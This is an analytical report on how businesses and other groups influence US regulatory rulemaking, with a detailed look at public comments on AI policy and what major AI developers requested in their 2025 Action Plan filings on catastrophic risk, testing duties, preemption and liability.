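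The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of the apparent reward for expertise may be a reward for length. Carpenter and colleagues measured sophistication by counting technical terms and legal citations. An 80-page letter will contain more of both than a five-page letter, and more ten-word phrases that might turn up in the final rule. Carpenter and colleagues also say that a causal reading would need stronger assumptions than they think justified.

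Du's results point partly the other way. Letters with higher quality scores were more successful when Du ignored who had sent them, but once Du accounted for the sender, only length, not quality, still predicted success. Du infers that the sender's identity may matter more than the content. This could be wrong if the language model scored quality poorly, because the sender's identity would then reflect real differences in quality that the score had missed. The studies also differ in that Carpenter and colleagues compared companies with each other, while Du compared companies with professors. Good drafting could well determine which companies succeed, even if professors lose to companies for some other reason.

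That other reason could be favouritism, though it may come from fear of lawsuits rather than sympathy. Companies can afford to sue, and courts have struck down several SEC rules after industry challenges, including, in 2011, one that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate directors. Du suggests that the agency pays more attention to those who might take it to court. An official who disliked a company might still accept its request to protect the rest of the rule. Political sympathy explains less than one might expect. In a preliminary comparison, Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA was more inclined to weaken its air rules at industry's request under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush.

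Wealthier groups may also ask for changes that are easier for an agency to make. Companies mostly want a requirement removed or softened, while public interest groups often want one added. An agency that adds something nobody could have foreseen from the proposal may have to hold a second comment period, and a deletion carries less of that risk. Wagner and colleagues mention this as one explanation for the EPA's pattern of refusals. Du's data fit this explanation too, since 28 of the 49 material changes favoured managers and only 13 favoured shareholders. About 96 percent of the letters from public companies took the managers' side, so companies were usually asking for the kind of change the SEC made most often.

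This can't be the whole explanation for Du's result. Nearly three quarters of the letters from trade associations also took the managers' side, yet the associations did not do significantly better than academics. In Shapiro's data, covered earlier, the direction of a request also seems to matter only a little.

Companies may also make easier requests, and succeed more often, because they have already influenced the proposal. A company that has spent a year talking to officials before the proposal may need only small corrections by the time the comment period opens. An environmental group that sees the draft for the first time may object to its basic design, which the agency can hardly change without starting again. Comparing the same request from different senders would help to separate these explanations, but none of these studies did that.

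### How groups without money win

According to the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar has found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A joint demand from a union, a church group and a small-business association is harder to dismiss as special pleading than the same demand from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues read Dwidar's work less hopefully, noting that only certain coalitions seem to have influence, including those with greater resources.

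*Policy Influence* finds that coalitions also succeed more often when they recruit more members of Congress, and that these members side disproportionately with coalitions led by business. Wealthy groups can also hire former officials who know how an agency works, though researchers have only recently begun to study what the groups gain from this in rulemaking.

A poor group can sometimes succeed on expertise alone. One of the five highest scorers in the Dodd-Frank data was Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. It pointed out that a proposed limit on banks' investments left their top employees free to make the same investments themselves. The SEC extended the rule to employees exactly as the group had suggested. Another letter near the top, from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the proposed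 rule. Both senders told the agency precisely what to change.

Public interest groups may also succeed before the comment period, by getting an agency to propose a rule at all. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 air pollution rules under court orders, after lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of these lawsuits. Large plants' toxic emissions had gone effectively unregulated before 1990, so even a weakened rule was an improvement from an environmentalist's point of view. A study that only measures changes from the proposed rule misses this success. But Wagner and colleagues also suggest that an agency rushing to meet a court's deadline depends even more on information from industry.

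The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) looks beyond rulemaking and reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with a major change, they often name advocacy groups, although business groups are far more numerous. This doesn't contradict the evidence from rulemaking, because historians write about famous changes and not about the details of emission limits. The finding suggests that business has its greatest advantage on issues that few others follow.

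*Failure to Capture* argues that business influence is too limited to amount to anything close to systematic control over federal rulemaking. The studies above are consistent with this, since an agency that grants two thirds of the requests to weaken a rule still refuses the other third, and a company can have better odds than its opponents without controlling the result.

### How far do these findings apply to AI?

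None of these studies covers AI, and some apply to it better than others. The air pollution rules are probably the closest match, because the EPA could not write them without knowing how factories work. The law told it to base its limits on the best pollution controls already in use, so it had to learn about those controls from the companies that had them. Wagner and colleagues quote an official who wanted industry involved early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". They also quote a corporate official whose team spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had begun its own work. The corporate official said the draft had "a tremendous impact".

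Regulators of frontier AI are likely to depend on companies at least as much. Only a few firms train the most capable models, and they know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders can't check. A bank regulator can check one bank's claims against the records of thousands of others, but an AI regulator that hears from three developers has far less to compare. If all three want the same thing, it may have no independent way to test their claims. Rivalry between developers could help, since one company may want to correct another's figures.

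The threat of a lawsuit may explain much of what public companies achieve at the SEC, but it applies less well to AI policy. The threat depends on a binding agency rule, and most AI filings so far have gone to processes that don't produce one. If companies have an advantage in those processes, it would have to come from expertise, access or political sympathy.

It is unclear whether public attention to AI makes business more or less influential. Yackee's (2006) study of 40 rules, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress paid attention. Wagner and colleagues found that public interest groups filed about ten comments per rule when major newspapers covered the rule and between one and two when they didn't, though much of the coverage came after the comments. Both results suggest that companies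 would find it harder to dominate a prominent issue such as AI. But Du found that public companies had more influence on the rules that mattered most to managers, presumably because they tried harder.

The categories of industry and public requests may fit AI badly. For factory emissions, Wagner and colleagues could reasonably treat a request for a weaker rule as industry's and a request for a stricter one as the public's. That shortcut fails if a frontier developer asks for mandatory safety tests, or if a start-up and a civil liberties group both oppose them. A large developer might also support a strict rule because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. A study of AI policy would therefore have to record both what each filer asked for and what kind of organisation it was.

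## Who comments on US AI policy, and what evidence do they bring?

Individuals file most of the comments on US AI policy, but companies file more of the long ones than any other group. Company comments cite fewer sources than comments of the same length from other kinds of organisation. Tran and colleagues, who counted the citations, take this as evidence against the idea that companies gain control of AI policy just by supplying information in comments. However, counting citations can't measure information that only the company has.

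### Who files

The White House's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan drew 10,068 replies, according to NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that published them. About 93 percent came from individuals, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Over 90 percent of the individuals' submissions were extremely short, and about 95 percent concerned AI and copyright. Organisations sent 721 replies by IFP's count, or 755 according to *AI in every home* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

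IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' submissions. Of these, 605 concerned gathering evidence about AI's risks, for example by requiring developers to test their models. Frontier developers tended to avoid this topic and concentrate on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement.

Individuals also submitted most of the comments in a smaller docket. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked for comments on AI models whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can modify the model. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, 30 from firms, 25 from universities and think tanks, 17 from non-profits and 9 from trade associations.

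Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, found that most of these individuals had a direct stake in the issue, for example as engineers, artists or teachers, and that very few consumers took part. Most commenters seemed to support open models, though they worried about the risks. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites, only 23 percent of 1,128 people supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", while 47 percent opposed it. An official who used the comments to gauge public opinion could have wrongly concluded that the public favoured open models.

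More technical requests for comment can attract mostly companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how to secure AI agents, which can take actions such as running code without a person approving each step. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports over 80 substantive comments, filed in March 2026. Most of the filers it lists are companies and trade associations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A few university groups and think tanks also commented.

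Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that this mix makes regulatory capture hard, because the companies sell many different products and no single firm's preferences would define NIST's framework. They worry more that NIST might adopt one company's design as its standard. Even a voluntary standard could give that company a lasting advantage, because courts and insurers may treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care.

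This is a good argument against capture by one company, but an industry can also capture a regulator if its members want the same thing. Many of them agreed on one important point, with trade associations for software, telecoms and consumer electronics all urging NIST to keep its guidance voluntary.

### How Tran and colleagues counted evidence

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI terms, got 208 results and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. These contained 13,698 comments, of which they analysed 2,664. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, as well as near-identical comments, files with little readable text and supplementary attachments such as news articles.

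Tran and colleagues sorted the commenters into six types: individuals, companies, trade associations and other coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, and government bodies. Companies were the largest group, with 709 comments, or about 27 percent. Software assigned each organisation an industry code, and 84 of the 100 codes checked were right. The researchers grouped more than a thousand codes into five broad types, so some wrong codes would still have put an organisation in the right type.

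A language model then extracted the citations. To check it, Tran and colleagues marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citation sentences, links and references they had marked, and at least 80 percent of what it returned was correct. It did about equally well with web links and footnotes, so its errors probably don't explain the large differences between groups, even if some groups prefer one to the other.

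The final count was 26,540 citations. Websites made up 54 percent, research articles 20 percent, government documents 19 percent and legal sources 6 percent.

### Companies cite less than other organisations

Longer comments usually contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. They report the results as rate ratios, meaning the number of citations expected in a group's comment divided by the number expected in a company comment of the same length. The model predicts about four citations for a company comment of average length. The ratio for universities is 2.4, so a university comment of that length would have nearly ten.

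| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* | 1.5* |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* | 1.6* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

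*\*Too imprecise to distinguish from the figure for companies.*

Universities' lead comes mostly from research articles. Tran and colleagues write that companies cited less evidence of every type, but only the comparison with civil society clearly supports this. They also write in the abstract that universities, government bodies and civil society supplied significantly more research and legal sources, but for legal sources their estimates support this only for civil society. That sentence of the abstract omits trade associations and coalitions, which had the highest ratio for legal sources.

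Trade associations represent companies, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate and government documents at more than twice the rate. They cited research articles about as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations making the legal and governmental case.

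This is plausible, although the study didn't check whether companies and associations planned it. A developer can write about its own products, but an association has to speak for members with different products, and an argument about an agency's legal powers may suit them all. Legal citations may also help sway regulators, since banking comments with more of them shared more wording with the final rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Developers also lobby through trade associations, so someone who read only the developers' own letters would underestimate the legal support for the industry's case.

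### Whose research do they cite?

Tran and colleagues found that about half of company comments on AI policy cited the company's own papers or web pages, and that no group differed reliably from any other in how often it cited its own work. They had expected companies to do so more often than other groups, because an earlier study of comments on public health policy had found this pattern.

Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Some concentration is to be expected, since an organisation that comments often and cites heavily has more chances to cite itself. But large differences remained after Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and number of citations. Some organisations cited themselves at nearly six times the typical rate for their type, and others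 at about a sixth of it.

Companies stood out more in the kind of research they cited. They cited their own research articles 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64 percent) were to preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The share was 49 percent for civil society organisations and 39 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues present this difference only as a direction for further study. They are right to be cautious, because 75 citations is a small number and a few companies may have supplied most of them.

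Companies' own papers made up 16 percent of the research they cited, compared with 40 percent for universities. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which states that business commenters most often refer to their own research.

A preprint is not necessarily weak evidence either. Preprints made up 42 percent of research citations, a share that did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of those preprints, 44 percent later appeared in peer-reviewed venues. AI changes so quickly that an official who waited for peer review would often be reading about outdated models. Still, a company that cites its own preprint is asking the regulator to rely on research that comes from an interested party and has not yet been peer reviewed.

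### Do these results rule out information capture?

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, but they accept that industry has enormous advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. However, a count of citations is weak evidence for or against capture through comments.

The main problem is that a company may have no source to cite for its most valuable information. In the NIST docket, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised AI agent causes the harm. An official could learn a lot from that point even without a citation. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests supplies this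 kind of information and has nobody else to cite. A low citation count could therefore reflect the information advantage that worries critics.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of quality. A regulator may learn more from one careful experiment than from twenty news articles. Some of the companies' technical evidence may be in the wrong category too, because Tran and colleagues' "website" group can include technical reports as well as blog posts. A safety report that a developer published only on its own site would probably count as a website.

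Comparing comments of equal length also removes differences in volume, which is partly how information capture is supposed to work. In Tran and colleagues' model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. If a company's letter were four times as long as a university's, the model would predict more than twice as many citations in the company's letter, even though companies cite less at any given length. The total matters to an official who has to read and check everything, and companies also sent more of the long comments than any other group.

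The two-page limit removed at least 8,327 comments from individuals, most of them probably short letters about copyright sent in for the Action Plan. The limit makes sense in a study of citations, because short letters rarely contain many, but it means that companies are the largest group only among commenters who wrote at length. The sample is also narrower than 40 dockets suggests, since one of the main statistical models is listed as using comments from only 26.

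Tran and colleagues also borrow the policy scholar Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before officials, and "honest brokers", who widen them. They describe companies as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because civil society organisations cite more evidence of every type. This seems too generous to civil society, since a group can cite court cases, journal articles and government reports all to argue for a single ban. Tran and colleagues concede that they did not record which policies a comment supported.

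Finally, the study does not measure influence. Many of the requests never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence changed one. As part of NIST's response to the comments on AI agents, for example, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. They write that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and suggested that the government offer guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information. NIST has acknowledged the comments, but such a summary can't show which evidence, if any, will affect its guidance.

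### Whose concerns appeared in the Action Plan?

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics in the letters about the Action Plan with those in the finished plan. It uses topic modelling, which infers the subjects of a text from words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

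A shared topic is weak evidence of influence, because a plan can cover a company's subject and still reject its request. For example, a letter asking for tighter export controls and a letter asking for looser ones are about the same topic. The White House had also steered the replies. According to NITRD, the plan's purpose was to sustain American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies, so companies had good reason to write about these subjects. The plan might therefore have resembled their letters even if no official had read them.

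Copyright was the clearest gap between the letters and the plan. IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters raised it, but the plan did not mention it. President Trump did discuss copyright in the speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation.

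## What do developers' filings say about catastrophic risk and alignment?

In their 2025 submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all named biological weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of AI, but none raised alignment. Of the three, only Anthropic asked for a legal duty to test models, and it wanted this only if evidence of critical risks emerged. OpenAI and Google asked for protection from state laws on frontier models.

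The companies were writing to an administration that had said one aim of its plan was to spare them burdensome requirements. A month before the deadline, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the technology newsletter Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. OpenAI and Google both quoted friendlier lines from the same speech on the first pages of their filings.

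### Which dangers do they name?

Anthropic (2025) gave the fullest account. It expected that, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and be able to work alone for weeks. Its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had found "concerning improvements" in the model's ability to help with aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 capable enough to threaten national security, but a later model might be, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

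In all of Anthropic's examples, a hostile person or state causes the harm, either by asking a model for help with a weapon or by stealing the model. Anthropic hardly mentions models that cause harm because they pursue the wrong goal. It comes closest in the last item of a list about laboratory security, where it proposed a study of requirements that might become appropriate "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. This may refer to loss of control, but the rest of the list is about spies and thieves, so it may equally refer to protecting the models from them.

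One commenter on a copy of Anthropic's announcement posted to the forum LessWrong wanted the company to admit that "bad things could still happen by accident", and that preventing them would mean changing what developers build, not just testing it afterwards. The complaint matters in practice because accidents need different remedies from theft and misuse. Better security protects against theft, and tests for weapons knowledge help against misuse, but neither would do much about a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use.

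OpenAI's filing, signed by Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, mentions weapons of mass destruction once. The mention is a parenthesis, "(e.g., cyber, CBRN)", in a line about national security risks that frontier models make worse (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). *What AI companies want from Trump*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, criticizes Lehane's five-page introduction for not mentioning AI risks once. That is slightly unfair, because Lehane warns there that China could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that governments might use AI to control their citizens. But he mentions no danger from OpenAI's own models in the introduction.

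Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, but it gave the subject more space than OpenAI did. It asked for research with the national laboratories on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it wanted the government to maintain its own ability to evaluate frontier models for such dangers. It also proposed federal guidelines for "responsible scaling" and research on safeguards that users can't tamper with. Google cited progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, as a reason for new federal effort.

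All three companies used "align" or related words, but to describe countries, laws, policies and industries. OpenAI, for example, wanted as much of the world as possible "aligned to democratic values". None used them to describe whether an AI system does what people intend, and none used the word "catastrophic".

The companies' silence does not amount to opposition, and it could have innocent explanations. The White House had not asked about alignment, and a company may regard it as a research problem for its own staff to solve. Companies may also leave extreme risk to a joint body, much as Tran and colleagues suggest that they leave legal arguments to trade associations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, filed in the same docket and described its work as managing the most significant national security and public safety risks from frontier AI. Still, Anthropic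 was predicting systems of Nobel-level ability within about two years, so it seems odd to leave out whether such systems would follow instructions.

Counting words is a poor way to measure these omissions. Platformer reports that "safety" appears once each in the OpenAI and Google filings and never in Meta's, but Lehane used it three times in OpenAI's. He was not discussing danger in any of the three cases. One was in the name of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models, and the other two were in a request that the government represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. Anthropic, by contrast, discussed biological weapons at some length but used "safety" only in the names of institutes and a report.

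All three companies gave most of their pages to other subjects, such as electricity, government purchasing and export controls. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Google's public summary of its filing began with investment and energy.

### Which duties would they accept?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that the Commerce Department should be able to test frontier models, but disagreed over whether developers should be free to refuse. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the department's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, and Google wanted the department to create voluntary evaluations for major AI risks.

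Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test their models for critical national security risks, but only "if there is evidence" that AI poses such risks. The government would first have to acquire the staff, computers and test methods to produce and weigh that evidence. This is a cautious safety-critical position, as defined earlier. Anthropic did not name an agency to impose the requirement, a penalty for breaking it or the amount of evidence that would trigger it. It also did not ask that developers be required to hold back models that test badly.

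The case for waiting is reasonable, because a government that doesn't know how to test for biological weapons knowledge can't write a sensible rule requiring such tests. But the condition is partly circular, because testing is the main way to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic answered that the government should be able to assess any powerful system, foreign or domestic, so the evidence need not come only from willing developers. That would work for models on the market, but less well for an unreleased model whose developer declined to cooperate.

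Anthropic had just reported that one of its models was getting better at helping with biological weapons, and it is also unclear why this evidence did not already meet the condition. Presumably Anthropic thought that "concerning" fell short of "critical", but it did not explain the difference.

Two of Anthropic's other requests would have bound some developers, although it presented them as matters of trade and purchasing. It asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which could stop a company from releasing those weights publicly. It also suggested security requirements for AI systems that the government buys, which would bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

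Lehane asked for no binding safety duty. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing information about risks and capabilities. In return, the company would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from some state laws. Lehane did not say what would happen if a participating company's model failed a test, or whether a company that hid a bad result would lose its protection.

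By contrast, one passage in the introduction offers developers and users freedom if they follow "common-sense" technical standards for safety and accept responsibility for breaking them. That is close to accepting a safety duty in principle, but the detailed proposals would only have the government coordinate the development of standards.

OpenAI did not object to mandates in general. To help local research, Lehane suggested "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities" (compute is the computing power used to train and run models). Lehane also listed security requirements for data centers in partner countries, including protection of model weights.

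Google opposed safety duties more openly. In a passage mainly about foreign rules, it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". It also wanted the United States to oppose broad disclosure requirements, which it said could expose trade secrets and show adversaries how to get around a model's protections.

Yet Google did propose an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer whose model had capabilities critical to national security would show that it had worked with its own government on narrow, rigorous tests. Other countries would then accept the results instead of repeating the tests. Google called this a norm, not a legal duty, but it could become hard to avoid if foreign governments required it for market access.

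Accounts of the other three filings, from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, report no request for a binding duty to reduce catastrophic risk. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), quotes Meta's argument that export controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". It describes Microsoft as favouring regulation by sector and level of risk, built on existing law and NIST's risk-management framework. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a news summary, reports that Microsoft supported laws against deepfake fraud, in which criminals use fabricated audio or video, and that Amazon wanted the White House to promote international standards.

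The dispute over model weights shows why it matters whom a proposed rule would burden. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so export restrictions could have disrupted its business. They would have had little effect on Anthropic, which sells access to Claude without publishing the weights. A duty to test would also burden Anthropic less than it would burden a rival that didn't already run such tests. Both ideas could still be right, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a burdensome rule for the sake of safety.

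Some critics argue that developers talk about catastrophic risk to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Transformer says these filings refute that theory. They are strong evidence against it in the case of OpenAI and Google in 2025, since neither asked for such rules, but weaker evidence in the case of Anthropic, which asked for some.

### Protection from state laws and liability

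Lehane complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills so far that year, and that this patchwork could slow innovation. But the laws OpenAI specifically proposed preempting were those on "frontier model security". Its example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. So OpenAI used the burden of all AI bills to argue for relief from the few that dealt with frontier safety. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant that relief.

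The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the state laws. Under OpenAI's plan, a participating developer would be free of state rules on frontier security and would have no binding federal test to pass. Companies that stayed out would not get that exemption, which would give them an incentive to join. Google also asked for preemption and for a single national framework, focused on national security, for frontier models. Transformer points out that it is unclear what Google thought this framework should contain.

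Google also wanted to limit developers' responsibility for harm. It wrote that whoever has the most control over a step in a system's life should bear the responsibility and any liability for that step. But it added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", and it made no exception for mass casualties. These two positions seem to conflict if a developer releases a model with weak safeguards and a customer uses it to design a pathogen. The developer built the safeguards, so it would seem to be responsible for them under the first position, but the second would excuse it. Platformer reads the filing as a request to be excused in such a case, which is a fair reading of the sentence about misuse.

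Anthropic neither asked for preemption or liability protection nor objected to them, so its filing doesn't show whether it would have opposed a law that granted OpenAI's requests. Meta complained that inconsistent state rules would raise costs and hold back innovation, according to PYMNTS.

### The six filings compared

The table compares the companies' filings on the same questions. Carvão and colleagues, Platformer and PYMNTS describe the filings by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but do not list everything in them, so "none reported", unlike "no", means a filing may still address the question.

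| Company | Names a catastrophic danger? | Mentions loss of control or alignment? | Main source of danger | Binding duty on developers to reduce catastrophic risk? | Preemption or liability protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, biological weapons and cyberattacks | Possibly, in a proposed study of "highly agentic models" | Misuse, theft, China | Testing, if evidence of critical risk emerges; export limits on some weights; no penalty named | Requests neither |
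| OpenAI | In passing, CBRN and cyberattacks | No | China, misuse, theft | No; cooperation is voluntary | Requests both |
| Google | Yes, CBRN and cyberattacks | No | Misuse, foreign competition | No; opposes "checkpoints" on model development | Requests preemption and no responsibility for users' misuse |
| Meta | None reported | None reported | China | None reported; opposes export controls on open weights | Objects to varied state rules |
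| Microsoft | None reported | None reported | Hostile states, fraud | None reported | None reported |
| Amazon | None reported | None reported | Foreign rivals, open models | None reported | None reported |

### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues tried to describe the whole docket. They read 45 responses closely and had a language model classify all 10,068 by type of sender and by "worldview". The six worldviews were:

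- accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and transparency
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and data
- safety advocates, who put long-term and catastrophic risks first
- public interest AI, for those concerned with rights and equal access
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset

Each response could get two labels. The model discarded 485 responses as vague, off-topic or unserious. That left 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "civil society". Carvão and colleagues conclude that industry mostly wants American leadership and light regulation, and that advocacy for safety is "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. They find that civil society is more open to rules that reduce risk.

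The groups are broader than their names suggest. Big Tech included Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin, and most of its 16 companies do not train the most capable models. Uber's silence on loss of control, for example, is little evidence of what AI developers think. In the count of all responses, civil society included JPMorgan Chase, the US Chamber of Commerce and every private individual. Individuals sent most of the responses, mainly about copyright, so the numerical contrast between industry and civil society largely reflects differences between companies and people worried about their creative work.

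Carvão and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Flash and chose Gemini because it was much cheaper. The two models' labels matched about 99 percent of the time for type of institution, but only about 85 percent of the time for worldview. If that rate held for the 9,583 remaining responses, GPT-4 Turbo would have given about 1,400 of them a different worldview label, including two or three of the 16 from Big Tech. Agreement may well have been lower for the company filings, since a long document with many requests is harder to sum up in two labels than a short letter about copyright.

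Two models can also agree and both be wrong. The methods section describes manual corrections of a few mistakes but no systematic comparison with labels chosen by people. Carvão and colleagues added rules and counterexamples to the prompt to handle ambiguous cases, but give no new agreement figure for the revised prompt.

Some of those rules influence the results, and the count may therefore understate how much companies said about safety. The prompt tells the model to choose "national security hawk" whenever a comment emphasises American leadership in international competition, including any talk of a global race or export controls. Since the White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, almost any company trying to please it would have met this test. A filing that also opposed regulation would then qualify as accelerationist, which would use up its two labels even if it contained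 a page on biological weapons. The prompt also lists "safety act for AI" as a hawkish expression.

The close reading has the opposite problem with Intel. Carvão and colleagues name it as a safety advocate alongside Anthropic because it recommended security features built into computer chips. They define a safety advocate as someone who puts catastrophic risk first, but most of what they quote from Intel is about keeping data private and in its owner's custody. Their choice is partly defensible, since Anthropic asked for standards for a similar technology to stop thieves from copying model weights. Still, if protecting data were enough, most cybersecurity companies would count as safety advocates too.

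They also overstate how tough Anthropic's position was. They describe Anthropic as arguing for binding regulation and mention the condition on testing only in a quotation. They quote it as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", when Anthropic wrote "significantly harm the entire export control regime".

Even so, the filings support their main finding. Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI or Google to see the government impose a safety duty on developers, but the gap was smaller than labels such as "safety advocate" and "accelerationist" imply. On testing, the difference was whether voluntary cooperation should ever become compulsory.

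### What can a filing reveal about a company's views?

A filing is good evidence of what a company was willing to request in public, but much weaker evidence of what it believes, because the company chooses its arguments for the reader. When critics attacked OpenAI's submission, an employee who posts as Roon replied that the company was "crafting their communication to the audience", according to Transformer. In the newsletter's view, the document did not show what OpenAI's leaders really expected from AI. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thinks Anthropic similarly presented AI risk as a matter of national security to make its message easier to accept.

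The best check is to compare what the same company has told different governments. In its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) said it was building AI with "responsibility and safety as a priority". In a filing to the NTIA under President Biden, Meta (2024) argued that openness leads to "better, safer products". In 2025, Meta presented open models as the way to beat China, and its filing did not use the word "safety", if Platformer's count is right.

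Meta's central request hardly changed, which makes it a better guide to what the company wanted than the reasons it gave. The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* reports that in 2024 Meta wanted developers to decide for themselves how openly to release their models, and warned that restrictions would let other countries take the lead. Meta was therefore appealing to American leadership before President Trump returned to office, though DeepSeek's success had since made that appeal more persuasive.

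This comparison is limited because the governments asked different questions. The British summit was about safety and the American request was about dominance, so a company that answers both honestly will stress different things. A change of emphasis therefore does not prove insincerity. Asking one government to impose a duty while urging another to reject the same duty would be stronger evidence.

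Microsoft's language seems to have changed less than Meta's. When NIST asked for views in connection with President Biden's executive order on AI, Microsoft (2024) began by saying it was committed to "the practice of responsible AI". Carvão and colleagues still found enough about trust in its 2025 filing to class it as a responsible AI advocate. They also found passages urging the military and intelligence agencies to adopt American models.

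In September 2025 the White House's science office, OSTP (2025), asked the industry an even narrower question, seeking priorities for "regulatory reform" and other action to promote AI. A second filing by Lehane (2025), dated the day comments closed, opens with America's lead over the rest of the world.

OpenAI has been more open about danger when the danger supported its request. In a letter urging the government to acquire more computing power for national security, OpenAI reported a "sharp jump" from one generation of models to the next in their ability to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. The letter is undated but refers to o3, a 2025 model, as OpenAI's former frontier system. The warning also gave the government a reason to buy the computing power that OpenAI's models need, so it may be less credible than a company's warnings about its own products usually are.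 Anthropic's warning in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly helped to show why the government needed a testing institute.

A developer's requests can also become firmer after it files. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which Anthropic published after the plan came out, welcomed the recommendations that matched the company's filing but called "AI development transparency standards" a crucial next step.

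Filings from 2026 suggest that some of the earlier silence was because the government had asked about dominance. When NIST asked about AI agents, Anthropic and Microsoft both raised the problem of an authorised agent causing harm, which can happen without a thief or malicious user. This is close to the accident that the LessWrong reader had wanted Anthropic to discuss a year earlier.

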